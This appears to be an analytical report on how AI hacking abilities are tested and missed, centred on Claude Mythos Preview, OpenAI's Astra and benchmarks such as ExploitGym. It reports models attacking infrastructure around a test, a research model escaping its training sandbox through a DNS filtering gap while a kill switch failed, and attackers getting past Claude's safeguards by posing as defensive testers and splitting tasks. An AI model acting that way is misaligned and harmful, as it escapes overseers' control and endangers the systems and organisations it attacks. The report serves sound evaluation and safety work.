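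OpenAI wrote another missing test only after an incident. The models that compromised Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw but did not score attacks on the systems around the test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company later added decoy targets to the infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did. The decoys measure a model's propensity to attack, but a test that records only whether a model completes its task can also miss a capability.

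### Tests that are too easy

A test can't distinguish between two models that both solve nearly all of it. If the hardest task would take an expert a day, a model that can do a day's work and one that can do a month's will get almost the same score. Epoch AI found that this had hidden part of Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, and the gap became clear only when harder tests came out.

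The highest possible score on a test can be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. In CyberGym, models try to crash programs using 1,507 known flaws, but Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague and treated 95% as a perfect score. For ExploitGym it used 65%, since the test's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the intended attack. A tester who didn't know this could see a score of 65% on ExploitGym and think the test could still measure a lot of improvement.

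The AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it estimated how long a hacking task Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the models succeeded so often on short tasks that the upper limits of the estimates became very uncertain. The institute also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute predicted that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to separate the best models, and planned to build defended ones.

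Testers can at least see from the scores when a test has become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI was also worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Specialists then directed it at a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

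Together, these results led OpenAI to place Astra at Critical, the highest level in its framework. The perfect score alone couldn't show whether Astra met that level, because Critical requires success against many well-protected real systems, and the test covered only known flaws in one program. A developer that stopped testing after the perfect score might have placed the model a level too low.

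### Tests of a different version

Developers often continue training a model while outsiders test it, so the published results may describe a checkpoint that nobody will use. This happened with Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute tested it on two cyber ranges, The Last Ones (an attack on a company network) and Cooling Tower (an attack on industrial equipment). McFadyen and colleagues, who work at the institute, confirm that the institute tested two checkpoints and that the newer one got better results.

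| Checkpoint | Results published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Newer | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The earlier checkpoint was already the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so that result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

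Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, had the stronger version from the start. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the version that partners received on 7 April, and attributes the institute's later results to the partners' version. Until mid-May, the institute's published range results were therefore for a weaker model than the one partners were using. The main change since Mythos's launch was in the testing, although Shah wrote that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities".

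Ten attempts are too few to show how much stronger the newer checkpoint was. Two equally good models, each with a 45% chance of success, would differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, and it also came out ahead in Epoch AI's wider collection of tests. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, so people who saw no great difference between the two companies' models were right about that version.

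The mix-up misled outside observers more than it misled Anthropic, which had already decided against a general release. It would have mattered more if Anthropic had based that decision on the institute's first results, because a late checkpoint can be far more capable than an early one, as GPT-4 was after post-training.

### Tests that come too late

Release tests are meant to protect the public from what customers might do with a model, but a model can cause harm before it has any customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three ways this could happen: someone could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals its developers didn't intend during training or internal use. METR points out that a company can end the risks from a model's use by taking it out of service, but thieves can steal the weights once they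 exist, even if nobody is running the model. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

Theft of a model's weights would also make its safety tests less reliable. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can assess misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Testers have an advantage when they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, but they lose that advantage if attackers get the weights.

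Companies now use new models heavily before releasing them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated the day the company announced Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic used the model internally before any customers received it. Employees used it for research, coding and security work, often as an agent without close supervision. It had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that the company was worried about, such as sabotaging safety research. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said this standard of care would not be good enough for much more capable models. A test timed for the launch would have come after all of this internal use. This doesn't prove that Anthropic tested too late, since it could test before allowing internal use.

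Harm can begin even earlier, during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up websites' numerical addresses. It also reports that the company's kill switch failed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

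A test before release could not have prevented the escape, because it happened during training. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and reviews each model before staff may use it, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

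Testing earlier has risks too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the Hugging Face incident were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full hacking ability. A test for a dangerous ability therefore needs strong containment, even when the testers expect the model to fail.

How early a developer needs to detect a new ability depends on the danger. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough tests after training could catch even a sudden ability in time, provided nobody steals the model first. They are less confident about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because it might do serious damage while the developer is still training it or using it internally.

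### Time to prepare safeguards

A developer can find an ability before release but too late to prepare for it. Suppose it needs eight weeks to build safeguards against a new hacking ability, and it finds the ability in testing two weeks before the planned launch. It then has to postpone the launch by six weeks or release the model with inadequate protection. A forecast eight weeks before the launch would have given it time to build the safeguards. If the model had already had the ability for a month before the test, employees would have spent that month working with it without the right safeguards, whether or not the developer postponed the launch.

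Developers hope to get earlier warning from precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Many therefore set a safety buffer, requiring safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this plan can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that it arrives before the next scheduled test, in which case testing more often would help. Or the same improvement may produce both abilities at once, in which case even frequent testing would give no warning.

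On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of evaluations, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

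On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests of attempts to bypass safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Waiting to release Astra gave OpenAI time to work on the safeguards. It could also build on earlier work, because it had published its framework in 2023 and had strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch since February 2026. A developer can prepare for an ability without knowing which model will have it first, but safeguards for an ability that nobody had considered would probably take much longer.

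Delaying the release doesn't reduce the risks inside the company before the model is tested. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development applies at the Critical level, but the company can't know a model has reached that level until it tests it. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. Astra may have had its new hacking abilities for some time before the stronger safeguards were in place. The objection is therefore right about the period before release, and a developer needs either a forecast or strong safeguards in place when training begins.

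For misuse by customers, the objection is weaker. If a forecast fails, a developer that controls access to its model can delay giving customers access, as long as it is willing to wait. Waiting may be expensive. OpenAI described great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Barnett and Thiergart warn that economic and political pressure can lead developers to accept quick, incomplete fixes, or to argue that the tests are too immature to justify stopping. They recommend setting conservative limits in advance and committing to halt development when a model crosses one.

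A delay at one company also gives outsiders less time to prepare than a forecast would. The AI Security Institute expects other models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview, and the organisations whose networks those models could attack can't delay their release. These organisations have to install security updates and tighten access to their systems before the next such model arrives.

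## Did Claude Mythos Preview gain new hacking ability, or could older models already do it?

In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, as far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so good at both that it did not release the model to the public. Critics replied that cheaper models could already find the same flaws. Several groups then tested older and smaller models on the same material, so there is unusually good evidence on what older models could do with better methods and what Mythos Preview could do with the earlier methods.

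### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Outsiders could check few of these results at first, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest.

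The company wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these skills. It attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similarly restricted release of a comparable model.

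### Building exploits

Anthropic's most striking comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The system card describes the test as 250 attempts and reports that almost every success used the same two flaws. Across this test and a version without those two, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws and Opus 4.6 only one, unreliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences.

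A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising flaws, so its first score had understated what it could do. Anthropic suspects that the model had been recognising those two flaws as good targets but failing to exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two harder tests that came from outside researchers, though Anthropic ran its own models on them. On ExploitBench, every model had the same scaffold and turn limit. In that setup, Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any. One other model gained full control for two flaws, but only in a proprietary scaffold. On ExploitGym, each model worked for up to two hours per flaw in the scaffold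 its developer recommended.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several models recent security fixes for Firefox and Windows, from which an attacker can work out what was wrong with the old version. They tested separately whether each model could trigger the flaw, usually by crashing the program, and whether it could then build a working exploit. The comparison here is between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, a newer public model.

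| Test | Task | Comparison model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 flaws | Trigger a described flaw | 67% (Opus 4.6) | 83% |
| Firefox, 18 fixes | Trigger the flaw | 11 (Opus 4.8) | 14 |
| Firefox, 18 fixes | Build an exploit | 2 (Opus 4.8) | 8 |
| Windows, 21 fixes | Trigger the flaw | 15 (Opus 4.8) | 18 |
| Windows, 21 fixes | Build an exploit | 0 (Opus 4.8) | 8 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Build an exploit | 15 (Opus 4.6) | 157 |
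| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Gain full control | 0 (Opus 4.6) | 21 |

Mythos Preview was moderately better at triggering flaws and far better at building exploits. But outside testers found that an early version could not break out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment by any new route.

Epoch AI combined its collection of hacking tests into a single index, using a modified version of the one it uses for general ability. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different papers. In its basic form, a model with ability θ has an expected score of

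1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

on a test of difficulty b, where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores together puts every model and every test on one scale, even if no model took all the tests.

Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The line would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a few other hard tests, so the index is mainly evidence about building exploits.

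The AI Security Institute's trend in time horizons, the length of hacking task that models can complete, broke at about the same time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model still gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then landed well above both trends.

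It is hard to say how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Two companies' models broke the trend within weeks of each other, so at least part of the advance was not unique to Anthropic.

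Counting only finished exploits probably makes the model's improvement look more abrupt than it was. On ExploitGym the success rate rose from 1.7% to 17%. If an exploit took five steps and every step had to succeed, raising the success rate per step from 44% to 71% would produce a jump of that size. Real exploits vary much more than this, but ExploitBench, which also scores intermediate stages, does show earlier progress. Models from Opus 4.6 onwards had begun to get through the middle stages, which older ones never reached, so a developer tracking those stages would have had some warning.

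For exploitation, most of the evidence points to new ability in the weights. In Anthropic's own searches, Mythos Preview worked in the same simple scaffold as earlier models. Older models mostly failed in scaffolds at least as good. Xiao and colleagues suggest that building exploits from published fixes has probably been possible "for a while" with enough time and a good enough scaffold. But they don't show an older model doing it at close to this rate, and because their experiment gave the models equal token budgets, it's unclear how much better an older model would have done with a much larger one. Opus 4.6 also succeeded occasionally, so the ability was not completely absent before.

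### Finding flaws

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight cheap models on one of Anthropic's showcase examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Each model received the single function that contained the flaw, with some explanation of what the function was for. All eight recognised the flaw. Most had open weights, and the smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

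The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. The prompt hinted at the kind of error involved. One model explained the flaw fully, another explained it partly, and a third still called the code safe. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, but acknowledged that the experiment does not show that these models could find the flaws in a whole operating system or turn them into attacks.

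Giving a model the function that contains the flaw removes most of the search and hides how often the model would raise a false alarm. After a reader objected that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort tested six models on it, three times each. The models reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms matter more in a large search because most code is sound. If a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them have a serious flaw, a model that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 10% of the others produces 999 false alarms, so about 1% of its reports are real. The same model would get a perfect score on a test that used only the 10 flawed functions.

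Two other security companies tried to repeat the discoveries with less help and got opposite results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested three flagship models and two open ones on two of the flaws, and reports that none found the flaws without extremely revealing hints. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 used a procedure that split each file into chunks and examined them one at a time. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, and Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three.

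Semgrep had also tested Opus 4.6, so the difference probably came from the procedure rather than the weights. This is an ordinary elicitation gap. It may be smaller in practice than this result suggests, because people who already know which flaw they are looking for can easily build a procedure suited to it. Semgrep's *Mythos* similarly objects that finding a known flaw again means little without a false-alarm rate and some evidence that the technique works elsewhere. Semgrep, Vidoc Security and AISLE all have a commercial interest in the answer.

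Previously unknown flaws are better evidence, and older models had found many of them. Carlini and colleagues themselves write that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, including in the core of Linux. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts more than 200 publicly catalogued flaws that AISLE's system found with widely available or open models.

The most awkward result for Anthropic came from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a report he received from someone who had run Mythos Preview on the code. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. The curl team judged one to be a real vulnerability of low severity, three to be false alarms, and one to be an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous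 eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better than those tools and called the hype "primarily marketing".

The comparison is not quite fair, as Stenberg acknowledges, because the earlier tools had easier flaws to find. Those tools had not found everything, and the Mythos Preview scan evidently missed a good deal too. Within weeks, the curl team had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, including the one from Mythos Preview, and outside researchers using AI were sending in more than one report a day. Epoch AI took the scan's result as a sign that the earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. That may be so, but a single scan run by someone else sets only a lower bound on what the model could find in curl.

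Findings in other software suggested the opposite. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports that Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities before a single Firefox release. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

But the organisations had also started searching much harder. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, so $100 million in credits would pay for roughly 5,000 searches of that size. If Anthropic had given away the same amount in Opus 4.6 credits, the number of published vulnerabilities would surely have risen too, though nobody knows by how much.

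Separating the effect of a better model from the effect of more spending requires giving old and new models the same effort on the same code. Carlini and colleagues come closest to doing this. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, complete control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

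On this test, Mythos Preview was a little over twice as good as Opus 4.6 at finding something wrong. Running Opus 4.6 several times might have closed part of that gap, but no obvious number of runs would have done the same at the top level. The ratio is rough because the test is Anthropic's own and mixes finding flaws with exploiting them.

Older models could therefore find serious flaws, given suitable procedures and enough attempts, and Mythos Preview does it more readily. Its practical advantage may be that it can check its own findings. A model that can build an exploit can show that a flaw is real, which saves the people who read its reports a lot of work. Stenberg found barely any false alarms among the roughly twenty other bugs that the curl report listed alongside its five security claims. In Anthropic's own sample of 198 reports, expert reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating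 as the model in 89% of cases.

### What produced the gain

Anthropic credits general improvements, but a more specific hypothesis is that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, and that this training contributed much more than a larger pretraining run did. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of software to practise on. Anthropic also already had the isolated environments it used to train coding agents and test for dangerous skills. The model also seems to have improved more at hacking than at most other subjects, as one would expect if training had targeted hacking.

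The hypothesis is informed speculation, and it contradicts Anthropic's statement unless one reads "explicitly" narrowly. For example, a company could train a model heavily on finding and fixing bugs without ever asking it for an attack.

Results outside hacking suggest that training on hacking is not the full explanation. Anthropic maintains its own version of Epoch AI's general index, based on hundreds of mostly internal tests. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. That trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was roughly 5 months ahead in general ability. Epoch AI's figure for hacking was similar, at 7 months. The two figures come from different tests and trend lines, and Anthropic warns that few of its tests are hard enough to place the model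 precisely. Still, training on hacking alone is unlikely to have raised a general index by this much.

Anthropic attributes the general gain to advances by its human researchers but doesn't describe those advances. Scale may also have contributed. Mythos Preview costs several times as much to use as Opus 4.6, which suggests but doesn't prove that it is larger. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the old trend.

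An outside group could test the hypothesis by training an older open-weight model intensively on hacking tasks and counting how many ExploitBench flaws it could then exploit. A high score would mean that developers can add such skills without a new pretraining run. Anyone with the weights of a capable coding model and enough practice environments could then do the same, even if the model's release tests had correctly found no such ability.

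## Which source has produced more surprises so far?

Nobody seems to keep a public register of capability surprises, so any count relies on cases that somebody noticed and wrote up. In the thirteen cases considered here, missed abilities clearly account for more of the discoveries made after a model's release. New abilities make up more of the developments forecasters failed to predict, though the evidence for this is weaker.

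### Abilities drawn out of a finished model

While training GPT-3, OpenAI noticed that the model could use Italian and program in Python, which the company had not anticipated. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (2023) quotes this from a press account of a talk by Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who co-founded Anthropic. Amodei said a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. The ability to make websites was already in the released weights, but OpenAI apparently hadn't tested for it, so no test had underestimated it.

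Another early case came from adding one sentence to a prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (spring 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, on twelve sets of problems. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. The sentence helped substantially on eight of the twelve sets, but not on the two that tested common sense.

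The size of such a gap depends on how bad the first prompt was. One test asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. The model scored 12.8% with one ordinary prompt and 53.8% with another, which is about what guessing would give. Step-by-step prompting raised those scores to 91.4% and 87.8%, gains of 79 and 34 points. On GSM8K, ordinary worked examples in the prompt had already brought the score to 15.6%, so testers who used them were missing about 25 points instead of 30.

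Chess is a less clear case. In 2023 many people thought ChatGPT couldn't play, because it kept making illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reported that with the right prompt it played at a rating of around 1000, roughly the level of a casual player. A later correction added that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that completes text instead of chatting, consistently made legal moves and played at 1800 to 2000, the level of a strong club player. Users discovered this within days of its release.

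The chat model therefore had a hidden ability, but the stronger play came from a model with different weights. Rauno lists several proposed explanations, including scale, more chess games in the training data, and chat training that damages the skill. Scale alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-4 also lost games to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, often by proposing illegal moves.

The remaining cases of this kind involve hacking and codes. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, built a scaffold called Naptime, with which GPT-4 Turbo did much better on a test of buffer overflows. Meta, which created the test, had concluded that current models were unlikely to change hacking much. But Meta's prompt gave the model a whole source file and required it to answer without reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, look through the code, run Python and use a debugger.

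GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's harder test of memory errors rose from 16% to 76%, but much of that gain was not hidden ability. With the original prompt, 20 attempts and more reliable crash detection raised the score to 42%. Some of the programs also had an easy, unintended way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the model scored 32% with the original prompt and 55% in Naptime, a gap of 23 points.

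In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises at high-school level. In a basic scaffold with one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks. With more tools, more turns, a prompt to reason before each action, a planning step and five attempts, it solved 79. Google DeepMind had earlier reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of the exercises, but the Palisade researchers didn't run Gemini, so they didn't show that DeepMind had underestimated it.

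Some of the exercises were probably in GPT-4o's training data. When the researchers told the agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine tasks right. Excluding those nine barely changes the result, since GPT-4o solved at least 70 of the other 76 with the better scaffold and at most 26 with the basic one. Memorised solutions could have helped in less obvious ways, but they would have been available with both scaffolds.

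In a 2026 case, persistence was enough to reveal a missed ability. According to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, a researcher asked Claude Mythos to improve on the best known attack on AES, a standard encryption method. The model repeatedly failed to engage with the task or claimed it was impossible, so a tester who accepted its first few answers would have recorded a failure. After a short series of further prompts, in a scaffold that let it run experiments, it found an improved attack, though not necessarily a practical one. The work took about a week and $100,000 of computation.

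### Cases that are hard to sort

Training an existing open-weight model further and then testing it on exploits would help explain Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The coding company Cognition came close to running this experiment with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for agentic coding. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's own reinforcement learning added 5 to 6 points on many tests. Eleven weeks later, *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) described a second model trained from Kimi K3, with much larger gains.

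| Test | SWE-2, September | SWE-2.1, November |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software) | 24.1% | 41.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (work at a command line) | 24.2% | 50.0% |
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | 12.1% | 27.3% |

Mythos Preview scored about 17% on ExploitGym, though the test conditions may have differed. Cognition attributes much of its coding gain to training for general intelligence and long tasks, and says this also improved hacking. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is similar.

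Anyone who had used SWE-2 to judge how much outsiders could add to Kimi K3 would have been badly wrong. METR's tentative 2024 conclusion that outsiders can't easily improve a well-trained agent very much also looks weaker. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) had already disputed the idea of a ceiling on such gains, after their training at Cognition raised an earlier Kimi model's score on a coding test from 30.1% to 42.3%. But few outsiders can afford reinforcement learning on a model with trillions of parameters.

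The sorting rule doesn't clearly classify Kimi K3, because such heavy training may have taught the model the ability. Cognition's ExploitGym chart leaves out Kimi K3, so its starting score is unclear. The newer Kimi K3.1 scored 20.7%, which suggests that its developer's training could also produce much of the improvement.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used mostly standard open-source hacking tools. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as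 secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

A new scaffold clearly mattered, but so did the model. Anthropic says the attack depended on the model's general intelligence, ability to act as an agent, and access to tools, all of which had been missing or much less developed a year earlier. The company doesn't name the model version, so outsiders can't check what an older one would have done in the same framework. The attackers also bypassed a safeguard by telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic had expected hacking abilities to improve and was struck mainly by how quickly they had done so at scale.

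The factoring records of September 2026 also can't be assigned to one source. They concern RSA numbers, products of two large primes that a security company published as a challenge. The previous record dated from 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported at first that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but noted conflicting accounts. A later report, kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits graphics chips and AI agents.

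On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, credits Claude but doesn't say which model, so it could have been an internal one. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says Weis used idle graphics chips, so computing power may have mattered as much as the model. An expert who worked on the 2020 record told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 was "certainly feasible" and would take about three times as much computation as that record.

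### Abilities found before release

Other surprises were abilities that came with a new training run. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, whereas the usual approach had been to fine-tune a model for each task. Kojima and colleagues associate this ability with models of 100 billion parameters or more, though smaller ones could do it to some extent. Amodei, one of GPT-3's developers, told the investment firm a16z that its Python programming was what "really surprised me". More code in the training data is as plausible an explanation for that ability as the model's size.

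The jumps on BIG-Bench surprised people extrapolating from smaller models, but many of those jumps came from harsh scoring rules. Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits is the best-supported case of an ability that appears with scale, because older models mostly failed at the task even in scaffolds that were at least as good.

### The count

The table lists all thirteen cases. "Missed" means the ability was already in the weights people had tested or used, and "new" means it came with a new training run.

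| Case | What people believed | What they found | Time after release | Found by | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, websites | Nobody had checked | It writes website code | Soon | A user | Missed | Medium |
| text-davinci-002, word problems | 16% on GSM8K | 41% | Months | Academic researchers | Missed | High |
| GPT-3.5, chess | It can't play | Rated 1000; related model 1800–2000 | Months; days for the related model | Users | Missed | Low |
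| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 5% | 71% | About 7 months | Google's Project Zero | Missed | High |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 31% | 93% | About 4 months | Palisade Research | Missed | High |
| Claude Mythos, AES | "Impossible" | An improved attack | Unclear | A researcher | Missed | Medium |
| Kimi K3, exploits | Little left to gain | 27% on ExploitGym | About 4 months | Cognition | Unsorted | – |
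| Claude Code, espionage | People still run attacks | AI did 80–90% of the work | Unclear | Attackers | Unsorted | – |
| Claude, RSA-896 | Record of 862 bits | 896 bits | Unclear | An Anthropic researcher | Unsorted | – |
| GPT-3, learning from examples | Each task needs fine-tuning | A few examples are enough | Before | OpenAI | New | Medium |
| GPT-3, Python | Not anticipated | It writes programs | Before | OpenAI | New | Low |
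| BIG-Bench jumps | Scores stay near chance | Large models do much better | Mostly before | Several research groups | New | Low |
| Mythos Preview, exploits | Models rarely succeed | It often succeeds | Before | Anthropic | New | High |

Six cases were missed abilities, four were new ones and three can't be assigned to either group. The groups differ more clearly in when the abilities were discovered. All four new abilities were discovered wholly or mostly before release, while at least five of the six missed abilities were discovered afterwards. It is uncertain whether the sixth, the AES attack, was discovered before or after release.

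### How much of the lead comes from the way of counting

This result comes partly from the sorting rule. A released model's weights stay the same, so any ability that users later find was already there and counts as missed. GPT-3's ability to write websites counts as missed, even though a much smaller model might have been unable to write one with any prompt. An ability that appeared with scale would also count as missed if nobody had tested for it.

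Comparing the released model with a weaker one shows how much the new training mattered. Glazunov and Brand tested two generations of OpenAI models on buffer overflows, both with the original prompt and in Naptime. These are the average scores when each model had 20 attempts:

| Model | Original prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 100% |

With the original prompt, all of the points came from partial solutions. The stronger model gained almost nothing without the scaffold, and the scaffold added almost nothing to the weaker model, so the ability needed both the stronger model and the scaffold. But Naptime's prompt may have held back GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it didn't mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash, another weaker model, rose from 26% to as much as 72%, and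 they expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

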